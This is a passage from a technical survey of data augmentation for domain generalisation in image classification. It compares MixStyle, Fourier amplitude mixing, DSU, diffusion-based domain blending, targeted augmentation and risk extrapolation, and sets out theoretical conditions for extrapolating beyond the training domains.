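MixStyle fails when the statistics describe the class instead of the style. On PACS, accuracy was 82.8% with MixStyle after the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks, but adding it after the fourth reduced accuracy to 75.6%, below the 79.5% of the plain network. The fourth block's channel means go straight to the classifier, so they must carry information about the class. Giving an image of an elephant the channel means of a guitar image while keeping the label "elephant" is much like manifold intrusion, but inside the network.

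### Fourier amplitudes

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks are). Phase preserves most of the outlines, while amplitude carries much of the colour and texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, blend the amplitudes $A$ of two images and keep the phase of the first:

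$$\hat A=(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x')$$

Converting the waves back into pixels gives an image with the outlines of $x$ and a style between those of $x$ and $x'$. The new image keeps the label of $x$.

On PACS with ResNet-18, this step alone raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from paintings (77.6% to 83.9%) and sketches (69.5% to 77.4%). Accuracy barely changed on cartoons and fell by 0.3 points on photos. Xu and colleagues suggest that photos contain useful low-level detail that a network trained this way may ignore, so amplitude isn't purely style.

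### Does DSU stay inside the hull?

DSU adds random noise to the style statistics. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use the same re-normalisation as MixStyle but choose the new mean and standard deviation by

$$\beta=\mu(x)+\epsilon_\mu\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \gamma=\sigma(x)+\epsilon_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma$$

The two $\epsilon$ are draws from a standard Gaussian, and $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$ measure how much the channel's mean and standard deviation vary across the batch.

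If the batch contains only the two images from the MixStyle example, with means of 2 and 6, then $\Sigma_\mu=2$ and the second image's new mean is $6+2\epsilon_\mu$. This is above 6 half the time and below 2 about 2% of the time, so in this example DSU leaves the hull of the batch's means just over half the time. The claim by Li, Ren and colleagues that earlier augmentation mostly stays inside the hull therefore doesn't fit DSU, at least in the space of style statistics.

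DSU can also leave the affine span, because it draws the noise separately for each channel. If the sources have means of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in two channels, their span is the diagonal line through those points, but DSU can produce (1, 0), which is off the line. It can't change a statistic that is the same throughout the batch, because $\Sigma$ is then zero. In the earlier example, where all three sources have the same line thickness, DSU would produce new combinations of colour and contrast but never a thicker line.

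Li, Dai and colleagues report that DSU raised accuracy on PACS from 79.0% to 84.1% with ResNet-18. To test whether unbounded noise matters, they replaced the Gaussian with uniform noise between $-\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$, which reached 81.9%. They conclude that a Gaussian helps because it has no bounds. But the uniform noise is also weaker, with a standard deviation of only $0.58\,\Sigma$, and it too can leave the hull when an image is already near the edge, so the comparison doesn't establish that leaving the hull caused the improvement. The size of the noise does matter, since a fixed standard deviation of 1 in every channel reduced accuracy to 76.9%, below the baseline.

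### Results beyond the original tests

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, object that MixStyle and DSU change the statistics without regard to what the features mean. Their method, XDomainMix, sorts the features first. It trains one classifier to predict the class and another to predict the domain, and scores each feature $z^k$ by how much it contributes to the correct output $v$:

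$$\text{score}(z^k)=\frac{\partial v}{\partial z^k}\,z^k$$

Features with high domain scores are domain-specific. XDomainMix blends these with the matching features of images from other domains and leaves the rest unchanged. If a domain-specific feature is also important for the class, the method blends it only with an image of the same class. With a probability of 0.2, it drops such features, which forces the classifier to use other features.

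Liu and colleagues compare the methods on five datasets, taking some results from other papers. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from five hospitals, FMoW contains satellite images from five regions, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photos from four locations.

| Dataset | ERM | MixStyle | DSU | XDomainMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 62.6% | 69.6% | 80.9% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 32.9% | 32.5% | 35.9% |
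| PACS | 85.5% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 48.2% |
| DomainNet | 43.8% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 44.0% |

MixStyle scores below ERM on four of the five datasets, and DSU does on three, though the Camelyon17 figures vary by several points between runs. XDomainMix scores above ERM on all five, but by only 0.2 points on DomainNet. These results are much weaker than the gains of four or five points that MixStyle and DSU achieved on PACS with ResNet-18.

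Part of the explanation may be that DomainBed's ERM baseline already includes colour changes, which vary some of the same statistics. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' baseline also included colour changes, and their full method still raised PACS accuracy with ResNet-50 from 84.1% to 88.2%. The full method also adds a loss that makes predictions agree on original and altered images. The kind of shift probably matters too. The domains in TerraIncognita are camera locations, so style statistics are less likely to capture the differences between them than those between paintings and cartoons.

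MixStyle also scored below ERM in the 2026 mixture-of-experts comparison described earlier. *PatchDSU* (2025) extends DSU to keyword spotting, the recognition of particular spoken words in audio. It treats the probability of adding noise as a setting to tune, because the noise can affect accuracy on the training domain.

### Coverage or regularisation

When blending helps, there are two plausible reasons. The first is coverage. Blended styles fill the gaps between the sources, so the target's style is closer to something in the training set. The second is regularisation, which limits how freely the network fits the training data. Blending may make the network's output change more smoothly between examples, or make it rely less on style. Blending adds no coverage outside the hull, but regularisation can still help there. For example, a network that does not use colour will also work on images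 whose colours are far outside the hull.

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the second reason. Suppose augmentation changes a feature by a random amount with variance $v$, and the classifier gives that feature a weight of $w$. To second order, this adds roughly

$$\tfrac12\,c\,w^2v$$

to the expected loss, where $c$ is the curvature of the loss. Training therefore shrinks the weights on features that the augmentation changes a lot. If the augmentation never changes line thickness, then $v=0$ and its weight is unaffected. Regularisation can thus protect against a more extreme version of a difference that the sources already show, but not against a difference they lack.

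Several experiments help separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues compared mixing two images' styles to replacing one image's style with another's, which creates no intermediate styles. On PACS, replacement reached 82.1% accuracy and mixing 82.8%, compared with 79.5% for the plain network. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for amplitudes, with 82.8% for a full swap, 83.4% for blending and 79.9% for the baseline. In both cases, about four fifths of the gain came without any intermediate styles. Zhou and colleagues also found that drawing $\lambda$ from a less lopsided distribution, which produces more intermediate styles, reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 81.7%.

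Swapping still adds some coverage, because it can give a photo's content the colours of a cartoon. Xu and colleagues avoided this in a different test by setting all amplitudes to the same constant, which removes most of the style without adding new styles. They then trained networks on a single PACS domain and tested them on the others. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 pairs of training and test domains, including by 18.6 points for networks trained on cartoons and tested on sketches. The two exceptions were both tests on photos. This is good evidence that relying less on style can help even without added coverage.

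General-purpose regularisation doesn't have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tried Cutout, which hides part of the image, and DropBlock, which switches off patches of features. Networks trained with these methods scored 78.3% and 79.2% on PACS, slightly below the plain network. Apparently, making the network smoother or less specialised is not enough, and the perturbation has to target the style.

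The change in style also has to be large enough. When Zhou and colleagues mixed styles only within a domain, accuracy rose by 0.9 points, compared with 4.2 when they mixed across domains. Better coverage of intermediate styles could explain this difference, but so could regularisation, because styles from different domains usually differ more and so put more pressure on the network to ignore style. The evidence suggests that MixStyle and amplitude mixing work on PACS mainly by reducing reliance on style, with a smaller contribution from intermediate styles.

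### Blending inside image generators

A generator can avoid producing images that look like double exposures, and it can make changes that style statistics can't capture, such as different shapes or backgrounds. Generators are therefore the best available way to test what interpolation can do.

Bai and colleagues blend the generators themselves. They train StyleGAN2, a network that generates images, on one source domain and then fine-tune copies of it on the others. Because the copies share a starting point, their weights stay roughly aligned, and a weighted average of them still works as a generator:

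$$\theta=\sum_k\alpha_k\theta_k,\qquad \alpha_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

Here $\theta_k$ contains all the weights of the generator for domain $k$. The result is in the convex hull of the generators' weights, but its images may not be in the hull of the domains in any other space. Style mixing then combines some layers of one latent code with the remaining layers of another. No step removes bad images. With ResNet-18, accuracy on PACS rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, compared with 80.1% for mixup.

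Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, use Stable Diffusion 1.4 without further training. This text-to-image generator was already trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the web. They give it a source image, its class and a description of a source domain, as in "a cat in painting style". Each image gets a new version for every source domain, including its own. For VLCS, where the domains are hard to describe in words, a second image replaces the text. They keep every generated image.

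Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.5% on PACS, from 66.5% to 68.2% on OfficeHome, from 77.5% to 78.9% on VLCS and from 40.9% to 43.1% on DomainNet. The method generated more than four million images for DomainNet, which limited the experiment there to one training run with default settings.

It's less clear that these images lie between the domains. Asking for a painting is closer to translating an image into another domain than to averaging two domains. Hemati and colleagues support their interpretation with a two-dimensional plot of image features, in which paintings redrawn as sketches fill the space between the paintings and the sketches. But Balestriero and colleagues' warning about compressed data applies to such plots.

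Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues (2025), in *FDS*, control the blend more directly with a method called Feedback-guided Domain Synthesis (FDS). They fine-tune Stable Diffusion on all the source domains with short prompts that name the class and the domain. It generates an image by removing noise in 50 steps, guided by the prompt, and they try two ways of blending domains $D_i$ and $D_j$ for a class $y$:

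- Noise-level blending starts two runs from the same noise, one for each domain. After a chosen step, it averages their outputs at every step, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.
- Condition-level blending averages the encoded prompts before the first step, using $\alpha\,\tau(y,D_i)+(1-\alpha)\,\tau(y,D_j)$, where $\tau$ is the encoder. A single run then follows the averaged prompt.

The blending weight $\alpha$ is drawn between 0.3 and 0.7, so these blends are much closer to an equal mix than most of MixStyle's. Condition-level blending reached 90.5% accuracy on PACS, compared with 89.7% for the other kind of blending, and combining the two gave 89.4%.

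FDS then filters the images with a classifier trained on the original data. It discards any image that the classifier gets wrong, because the image may no longer show its class. From the rest, it keeps those with the highest entropy, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an entropy of 1.09, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. If the first class is correct in both cases, FDS ranks the first image higher. However, the filter also removes good images that the classifier gets wrong, and these may be the most useful for training the classifier.

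With ResNet-50 and otherwise plain ERM, FDS raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8% on PACS, from 76.2% to 79.8% on VLCS and from 64.6% to 71.1% on OfficeHome. Noori and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, and their results are one to two points below the published ERM figures. On PACS they also trained on extra augmented copies of the real images, which gave only 84.6%, so the gain isn't simply due to more training images.

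### How much comes from the generator's pretraining

Each of the three papers includes an experiment on PACS that first adds the generator, then cross-domain blending. The baselines differ widely, so only the steps within each row are comparable. The FDS row uses SWAD, a version of ERM that averages the network's weights over training.

| Method | Baseline | Generated images without cross-domain blending | With blending | With the final step |
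|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 50.4% (style mixing) |
| Hemati and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% | no further step |
| Noori and colleagues | 88.1% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% (filtering) |

In both methods that use Stable Diffusion, generating images without cross-domain blending helped more than the blending did. In Noori and colleagues' experiment, blending contributed 0.6 points of the 2.4-point gain, and the results vary by about 0.4 points between runs. Hemati and colleagues' figures depend on how they chose the training settings. When they chose the settings by accuracy on the target domain, generation within each domain scored 89.5% and cross-domain generation scored 89.6%. Images generated within a domain may also include variation from outside it, because Stable Diffusion can add variation from its web training data.

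Stable Diffusion's prior knowledge of the target domain may also contribute to the gains. Hemati and colleagues found that some of their generated images were near-duplicates of images in the unseen domain, judged by their CLIP features. They present this as a benefit of filling the space between the training domains. However, Stable Diffusion was almost certainly trained on many sketches, so it may be reproducing a familiar style instead of deriving it from photos, paintings and cartoons. Adding a description of the target domain to the prompts raised accuracy on PACS further, to 89.5%, but the task was then no longer strictly domain generalisation.

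Noori and colleagues' measurements also suggest that covering the target may not be the main reason blending works. They estimated the distance from the training data to each PACS target before and after adding the FDS images. For cartoons, the distance fell from 0.87 to 0.58, and accuracy with SWAD rose by 2.4 points. For sketches, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, yet accuracy rose by 4.1 points. For paintings, the distance increased from 0.39 to 0.44, and accuracy still rose by 2.3 points. If coverage were the main reason, accuracy should have risen most on cartoons.

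Part of the benefit could come from ordinary regularisation. With plain ERM, FDS also raised accuracy on held-out source-domain images, from 96.7% to 97.5%. The gain on unseen domains was much larger, at 4.5 points, although source-domain accuracy had less room to improve.

A cleaner test would repeat FDS with a generator trained only on the source domains. Bai and colleagues come closest, since they train StyleGAN2 on one source domain and fine-tune it on the rest. Their method was also the only one of the three in which blending added more than generation alone. It gained 4.2 points with ResNet-18, which shows that useful blends don't require a generator trained on web data. However, MixStyle gained the same amount on the same dataset and backbone without generating any images.

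## What a step beyond the training domains needs

Blending the training domains can't change a factor they all share, so a model that will be used on data with thicker lines or from an unfamiliar scanner may need training data from outside the hull. Most steps outside the hull don't help. A useful step goes in a sensible direction, keeps the labels correct and leads to a domain like those where the model will be used. The old labels must also be informative about the new domain.

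### Four requirements

A single domain gives no direction to move in, and several domains give one only if they follow a pattern. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, compare this to continuing a sequence of numbers. After 100, 202 and 301, a sensible guess is about 400, but −20, 1300 and 4 give no basis for a guess. Digits rotated by 0°, 15° and 30° suggest 45° as the next domain. Photos, paintings and cartoons have no such order, and exaggerating the difference between photos and cartoons may not lead towards sketches. If the sources do not vary in some respect, such as line thickness in the earlier worked example, that variation has to come from elsewhere.

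The need to preserve labels limits how far a step can go. A 6 rotated by 15° is still a 6, but at 180° it is a 9. Small changes can also make a label wrong. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 7 whose top stroke is altered until it looks like a 1. Whether a change is safe also depends on the task. Recolouring a leaf does no harm if the task is to tell oaks from maples, but if the task is to detect disease, it may make a healthy leaf look diseased.

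A new domain also has to be relevant. Inverting the colours of every photo creates a new domain with correct labels, but few models will be used on photographic negatives. Irrelevant domains take up training time and can teach a model to ignore useful information, such as colour.

Finally, the old and new domains need a shared structure. Suppose a model learns to recognise edible mushrooms in one region, and a poisonous species in another region looks the same. Altering the training photos won't help, even if every altered photo is labelled correctly, because the same appearance needs a different label in the new region.

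### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose a classifier has to sort images into two classes, and the target images never occur in the source domains. Imagine two worlds that are identical on the sources but give every target image opposite labels. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any method produces the same classifier $f$. Each target image that $f$ gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other, so its error rates add up to one:

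$$\mathrm{err}_1(f)+\mathrm{err}_2(f)=1$$

A model that is 90% accurate in one world is 10% accurate in the other. Augmentation doesn't avoid this problem, because images generated outside the source domains also need labels, and choosing those labels means assuming which world is real.

Restricting the model to a small neural network is not enough to guarantee extrapolation. Dong and Ma (2022) show in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that, under a mild technical condition, if the target contains inputs outside the range of the sources, two networks with only two layers can agree perfectly on the sources but differ greatly on the target. For example, the functions $0$ and $100\max(0,x-1)$ agree for every $x$ up to 1 but differ by 100 at $x=2$.

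Training selects one of the functions that fit the data, and the network's design affects which one. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that plain networks built from the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. They can learn a linear function from sufficiently varied data, but they get most nonlinear functions wrong far from the training data. For example, a ReLU network trained on $x^2$ between −1 and 1 eventually continues as a straight line outside that range. Choosing a network therefore involves an assumption about how the function behaves beyond the data.

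### Additive structure

Dong and Ma look for conditions under which two models that nearly agree on a source distribution $P$ must also nearly agree on a target distribution $Q$. In their simplest case there are two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with finitely many values each, and the model adds a separate contribution from each feature:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can have any shape. Let $\Delta_P(f,g)$ be the mean squared difference between the predictions of two such models on the source, and $\Delta_Q(f,g)$ the same on the target. The quantity to control is the largest possible ratio of the two:

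$$\tau=\sup_{f,g}\frac{\Delta_Q(f,g)}{\Delta_P(f,g)}$$

If $g$ is the true function, then $\tau$ is the most that $f$'s squared error can grow by, as a multiple, between source and target. They prove that

$$\tau\le\frac{2}{\lambda_2(\bar K_P)}\;\max_{i,t}\frac{Q(x_i=t)}{P(x_i=t)}$$

The maximum compares how common each single feature value is in the target and in the source. The other factor depends on which values occur together in the source. These co-occurrences form a graph with a node for each value of each feature, where the weight of the link between two nodes is the probability of that pair. The matrix $\bar K_P$ is the normalised signless Laplacian of this graph, and $\lambda_2$ is its second-smallest eigenvalue, which is positive if the graph is connected and zero otherwise.

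Suppose a model predicts delivery times from the weather (dry or wet) and the traffic (light or heavy). The training data contain three equally common combinations: dry and light takes 20 minutes, wet and light takes 25, and dry and heavy takes 32. The target is wet and heavy, which never occurs in training. An additive model must predict $25+32-20=37$ minutes. Here $\lambda_2=0.5$ and the largest ratio is 3, because wet weather makes up a third of the source and all of the target. The theorem gives $\tau\le12$, while direct calculation gives $\tau=9$. If the model fits the source perfectly, it also predicts the target correctly. The target is outside the hull of the three training combinations but in their affine span, with weights of −1, 1 and 1.

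The guarantee fails in three ways when its assumptions do not hold:

- If rain and heavy traffic together cause accidents that add another 15 minutes, the true time is 52 minutes. This extra delay is zero in all three training combinations, so the data can't reveal it.
- If the training data contain only dry with light traffic and wet with heavy traffic, the graph splits in two and $\lambda_2=0$. Nobody can tell how much of the delay is due to rain, so the prediction for wet weather with light traffic is arbitrary.
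- If the target includes snow, which never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite.

The theorem therefore covers new combinations of familiar values, but not new values.

Similarly, if $d$ continuous features each have the same distribution in source and target and every pair is jointly Gaussian, then $\tau\le d/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the source correlation matrix. For two features with correlation $r$, the bound is $2/(1-|r|)$, which is 2.5 for a correlation of 0.2 and 20 for 0.9. The bound grows because strongly correlated features are hard to separate, as rain and traffic were in the example.

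### Recombining familiar factors

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, apply the additive idea to image generators. Their decoder, the part of the model that turns a latent code into an image, produces a separate image for each block of the code and adds them up:

$$f(z)=\sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

An additive decoder was trained on pictures of two balls at different heights, excluding every picture with both balls in the upper half. It could still generate such pictures, but an ordinary decoder could not. On these unseen combinations, the learned factors matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one.

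Their theorem guarantees this result for every combination of values that each appear somewhere in the training data. It requires the real images to be additive too, the decoder to reconstruct the training images perfectly, and the training combinations to form one connected region, along with some technical conditions. When Lachapelle and colleagues used a disconnected region, the learned factors matched the true ones less well. Additivity fails when one ball hides part of the other, because adding the two images would show both where they overlap. The relevance requirement still applies, so the new combinations must also be reasonable. A generator that separated object from style could draw the first cartoon elephant from photos of elephants and cartoons of other animals, but it could not invent sketches.

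Interactions between factors don't always rule out extrapolation. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict the effects of drug combinations from tests of one drug at a time. Their model allows interactions but assumes that random variation enters before the nonlinear response, as in

$$Y=e^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the doses and $\varepsilon$ is the variation. A test with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$ gives a response of $e^2$, the same as a test with $\varepsilon=0$ and both drugs at a dose of 1. The spread of responses to single drugs therefore contains information about the combination. This requires the response to rise or fall steadily with $\varepsilon$, and it wouldn't work if the variation were simply added to the response afterwards. The neural network that they use in practice does not enforce all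 of the theorem's assumptions.

### Leaving the cause of the label alone

Kong and colleagues allow only factors that do not determine the label to take new values. They write an image as $x=g(c,s)$, where $c$ determines the class and $s$ covers everything else, such as background or camera angle. The target has a familiar $c$ but an $s$ outside the source range. If $s$ could affect the label, or if every factor changed at once, extrapolation would be impossible.

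How far $s$ can move depends on how much of the image it affects. A camera angle can change every pixel, so a cat seen from behind may look like another animal. For such changes, the theorem assumes a finite number of classes and requires

$$\mathrm{dist}(s_T,S)\le\frac{\min_{c\ne c_T}D(c_T,c)}{2J}$$

Here $S$ is the source range, $D$ is the gap between the images of two classes at the edge of that range, and $J$ is the fastest rate at which the image can change with the factors. If $D$ is 10 and $J$ is 2, then $s$ can move by at most 2.5, which shifts the image by at most 5, or half the gap.

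A background change leaves the object's pixels unchanged. The new image can then be any distance from the training domains, provided that the unchanged pixels identify the class and depend on one another in a way that lets the model find them. For example, a cow on the moon is still recognisable. The altered 7 does not meet this condition because its remaining stroke could belong to a 1.

In tests on artificial data, a method based on this theory classified 69–78% of target examples correctly, compared with 45–59% for a model trained only on the source. Each setting had only 50 target examples, so the results are too noisy to show whether accuracy falls with distance. The method also adapts to the unlabelled target example, which domain generalisation does not allow. Still, the conditions can guide augmentation. A background can change drastically if the object stays intact, but viewpoint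 and lighting should change only moderately.

### Smoothness

Smoothness can justify new values when the task is to predict a number. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) note in *Into the Danger Zone* that bounds with a penalty for distance, like the earlier one based on distance from the hull, are of little use for large shifts because more training data do not reduce the penalty.

They avoid the penalty by assuming that the target function is holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness in which the function's behaviour in one region fixes its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose each input ranges from −1 to 1 in training and from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ at test time. For suitable models trained on $m$ examples without noise, the largest error in the wider range shrinks at a rate of about $m^{1-1/p}$, ignoring logarithms, if

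$$\left(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}-1\right)\lVert b\rVert_1<\varepsilon,\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

The list $b$ describes how rough the function is in each input, and its entries must also shrink fast enough along the list. The total roughness allowance is $\varepsilon$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $p=1/2$, extending the range by 10% requires a total roughness below $0.36\,\varepsilon$. Extending it by 50% requires a total below $0.06\,\varepsilon$, so the function must be about six times smoother.

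Extrapolating beyond the training domains requires a stronger assumption than smoothness. A function that is zero up to $x=1$ and equals $e^{-1/(x-1)}$ beyond it has derivatives of every order, yet it matches the zero function on all training data from −1 to 1. Assuming that the target function is holomorphic excludes this case. That assumption suits many problems in physics and engineering, but class labels jump at the boundary between classes, so the guarantee does not apply directly to recognising a dog in a sketch.

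### Choosing which features to randomise

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, provide the clearest evidence that the choice of what to change matters. They sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all domains. In photos from automatic wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain, the four types are roughly these:

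| | Helps predict the species | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar at every camera | the animal itself | which way the animal faces |
| Varies between cameras | habitat, such as savanna or forest | incidental details, such as the number of trees |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping an image, varies only features that are similar across domains and do not help predict the label. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the incidental details but preserves habitat, which helps identify an animal that is blurred or partly hidden.

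Gao and colleagues analyse these choices in a linear model. Each of the $D$ training domains has $p$ random attributes, of which only $p_r$ affect the label. The model's inputs are noisy versions of all $p$. For example, when each domain is a camera and there are few cameras, a particular tree can identify the camera and so predict which species appear there. This clue is useless at a new camera, and taking more photos with the same cameras doesn't remove it.

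Let $C$ be the extra error from ignoring all the domain-dependent features instead of making the best possible use of them. With unlimited data from each domain, the expected extra error on new domains is

- at least $C(1-D/p)$ with no augmentation or generic augmentation, if $D<p$
- exactly $C$ with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are
- at most $C\left(\dfrac1D+\dfrac{2(p_r+2)\log(4Dp_r)}{D(1+\gamma^2r)^2}\right)$ with targeted augmentation.

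Here $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the attributes between domains divided by the variance of the noise, and it must exceed 1. The last bound holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D>2(p_r+2)\log(4Dp_r)/(1-r)^2$. In the paper's simulations, 5 attributes affected the label, 500 did not, and $\gamma^2$ was 10. For 200 domains, the formulas give an extra error of at least $0.60\,C$ without augmentation and, taking $r=0.2$, at most $0.07\,C$ with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation works because it adds variation in the many incidental directions that the source domains do not span, so the model has to learn only the five that affect the label. The condition on $D$ can't hold for three domains, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a dataset like PACS.

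In the simulations, the benefit of augmentation also depended on the amount of data. Generic augmentation did not help with 100,000 training examples, but it did with 5,000, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. With 5,000 examples, even domain-invariant augmentation beat no augmentation when there were few domains, but it fell behind as the number of domains grew.

Gao and colleagues designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets:

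- For iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species.
- For Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals, they randomly varied the colours of the stains but preserved the shapes of the cells. The training data came from three hospitals.
- For BirdCalls, which has recordings from nine training microphones, they pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the levels to imitate different microphone settings.

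Camelyon17 uses accuracy, while iWildCam and BirdCalls use macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and gives every species equal weight. On unseen domains, the score rose from 33.3% for the best competing method to 36.5% on iWildCam, from 75.3% to 90.5% on Camelyon17, and from 31.8% to 37.8% on BirdCalls. The competing methods included generic augmentations and methods that make features similar across domains. Mixup and the related CutMix sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because mixing two slides also mixes the shapes of their cells.

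To test whether preserving habitat matters, they repeated two of the experiments with backgrounds from anywhere:

| Score on unseen domains | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Backgrounds that preserve habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Preserving habitat added 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. It made no real difference on familiar microphones (75.6% with the habitat preserved and 76.0% without), so testing only on those would not have shown the benefit. But most of the total gain came from randomising the incidental details, even when this also destroyed the habitat information. This fits the simulations with little data but contradicts the linear theory's unlimited-data result, in which randomising everything never reduces the error below the guaranteed minimum without augmentation.

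Pasting animals onto new backgrounds recombines factors already in the training data, while varying stain colours can produce colours that no training hospital has. Both can work, and the large gain on Camelyon17 came from training on only three hospitals. The gains were smaller with CLIP as the backbone, from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17 and from 43.5% to 45.5% on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, CLIP without the augmentation did better than the original network with it.

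The main limitation is that someone has to know which features matter. Gao and colleagues relied on knowledge of habitats and stains and on outlines of the animals, and left it to future work to learn the augmentation from data. *Graph Structure and Feature Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) takes a step toward this for data made of linked nodes. The method uses trainable variance scores to select features that do not cause the label and extrapolates only those, because extrapolating features that do cause it may not help.

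### Between and beyond the training values

In controlled tests, models that were not given the right assumption struggled to learn the rule underlying the data. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models to infer factors such as an object's size or position from an image. The training data left out certain combinations of values, values between those included, or values beyond them. All 17 approaches struggled, whatever their architecture or supervision, and performance fell further on more realistic images. However, when only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models still inferred the other factors fairly well. This matters for classification because recognising a digit at an unseen angle doesn't require inferring the exact angle.

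Wang and colleagues compare the middle and the edge of a range using digits rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. Existing domain generalisation methods did noticeably worse when the unseen domain was 0° or 75° than when it was in between. The nearest source domain is 15° away in every case, so distance to it can't explain the difference. But the domains at 0° and 75° have a neighbour on only one side.

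Their own method uses the order of the domains. It trains one encoder for each current domain and another for the next, so that examples from the next domain land close to the average features of their class in the current one. It classifies examples from the unseen domain by comparing them with the class averages from the last source domain. It outperformed the other methods at the edges, and its lead grew with distance.

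The accompanying theory bounds the target error by the error on a predicted next domain plus two penalties. One penalty is for how poorly the learned step fits the known transitions, and the other is for how much the fit varies between transitions. That variation can't be fully measured from the source data, because it also depends on the transition to the unseen domain. Rotation satisfies the assumption of consistent transitions by design, since every step is 15°.

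## Reversing the mix to step outside the training domains

Negative weights can exaggerate the differences between source domains even when the domains have no natural order, as with photos, paintings and cartoons. Methods can apply these weights to the losses on the source domains, to the domains' style statistics, or to the features of individual images.

### Extrapolating losses

Risk extrapolation (REx) makes no new data and only changes how the losses on the source domains count. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* starts from training for the worst mixture, where no weight can be negative, and lowers the limit to $-\alpha$. The model then has to do well on the worst weighting in this larger set. That weighting gives $-\alpha$ to every source except the one with the highest loss, which gets the rest. Rosenfeld and colleagues state the result as an equality for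 $K$ sources:

$$\min_f\max_{\substack{\sum_i w_i=1\\ w_i\ge-\alpha}}\sum_i w_iR_i(f)=\min_f\max_i\Big[(1+K\alpha)R_i(f)-\alpha\sum_jR_j(f)\Big]$$

As with mixtures, infinitely many weightings reduce to $K$ cases. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest source loss and $\bar R$ the average, the quantity to minimise is

$$R_{\max}+K\alpha\,(R_{\max}-\bar R)$$

This is the worst loss plus a penalty for how far it exceeds the average loss. The penalty can favour a model that is worse on every source. Suppose model A has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on three sources, while model B has 0.42 on all of them. With $\alpha=0.5$, A scores $0.4+1.5\times0.167=0.65$ and B scores 0.42, so REx selects B, on the assumption that whatever makes A's losses unequal will get worse in the target.

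This bet pays off on coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when some labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the target. The target is in the affine span of the sources, with weights of 8 and −7. A classifier that uses only colour therefore has a target accuracy of $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$, while a perfect shape classifier stays at $8\times75\%-7\times75\%=75\%$. In the experiment, ERM reached 87.4% on the sources and 17.1% on the target. Training for the worst mixture raised the target accuracy only to 22.3%, but REx reached 66.1%. A simpler version, V-REx, reached 68.7%. It adds the variance of the source losses to their sum:

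$$\sum_iR_i(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_K(f)\big)$$

Some results on this task used settings tuned on the target domain. In DomainBed, with settings chosen on the source domains, V-REx scored 52.1% on coloured digits and ERM scored 52.0%. V-REx and ERM were also close on PACS (85.8% and 85.7%), VLCS (77.9% and 77.4%) and OfficeHome (66.7% and 67.5%).

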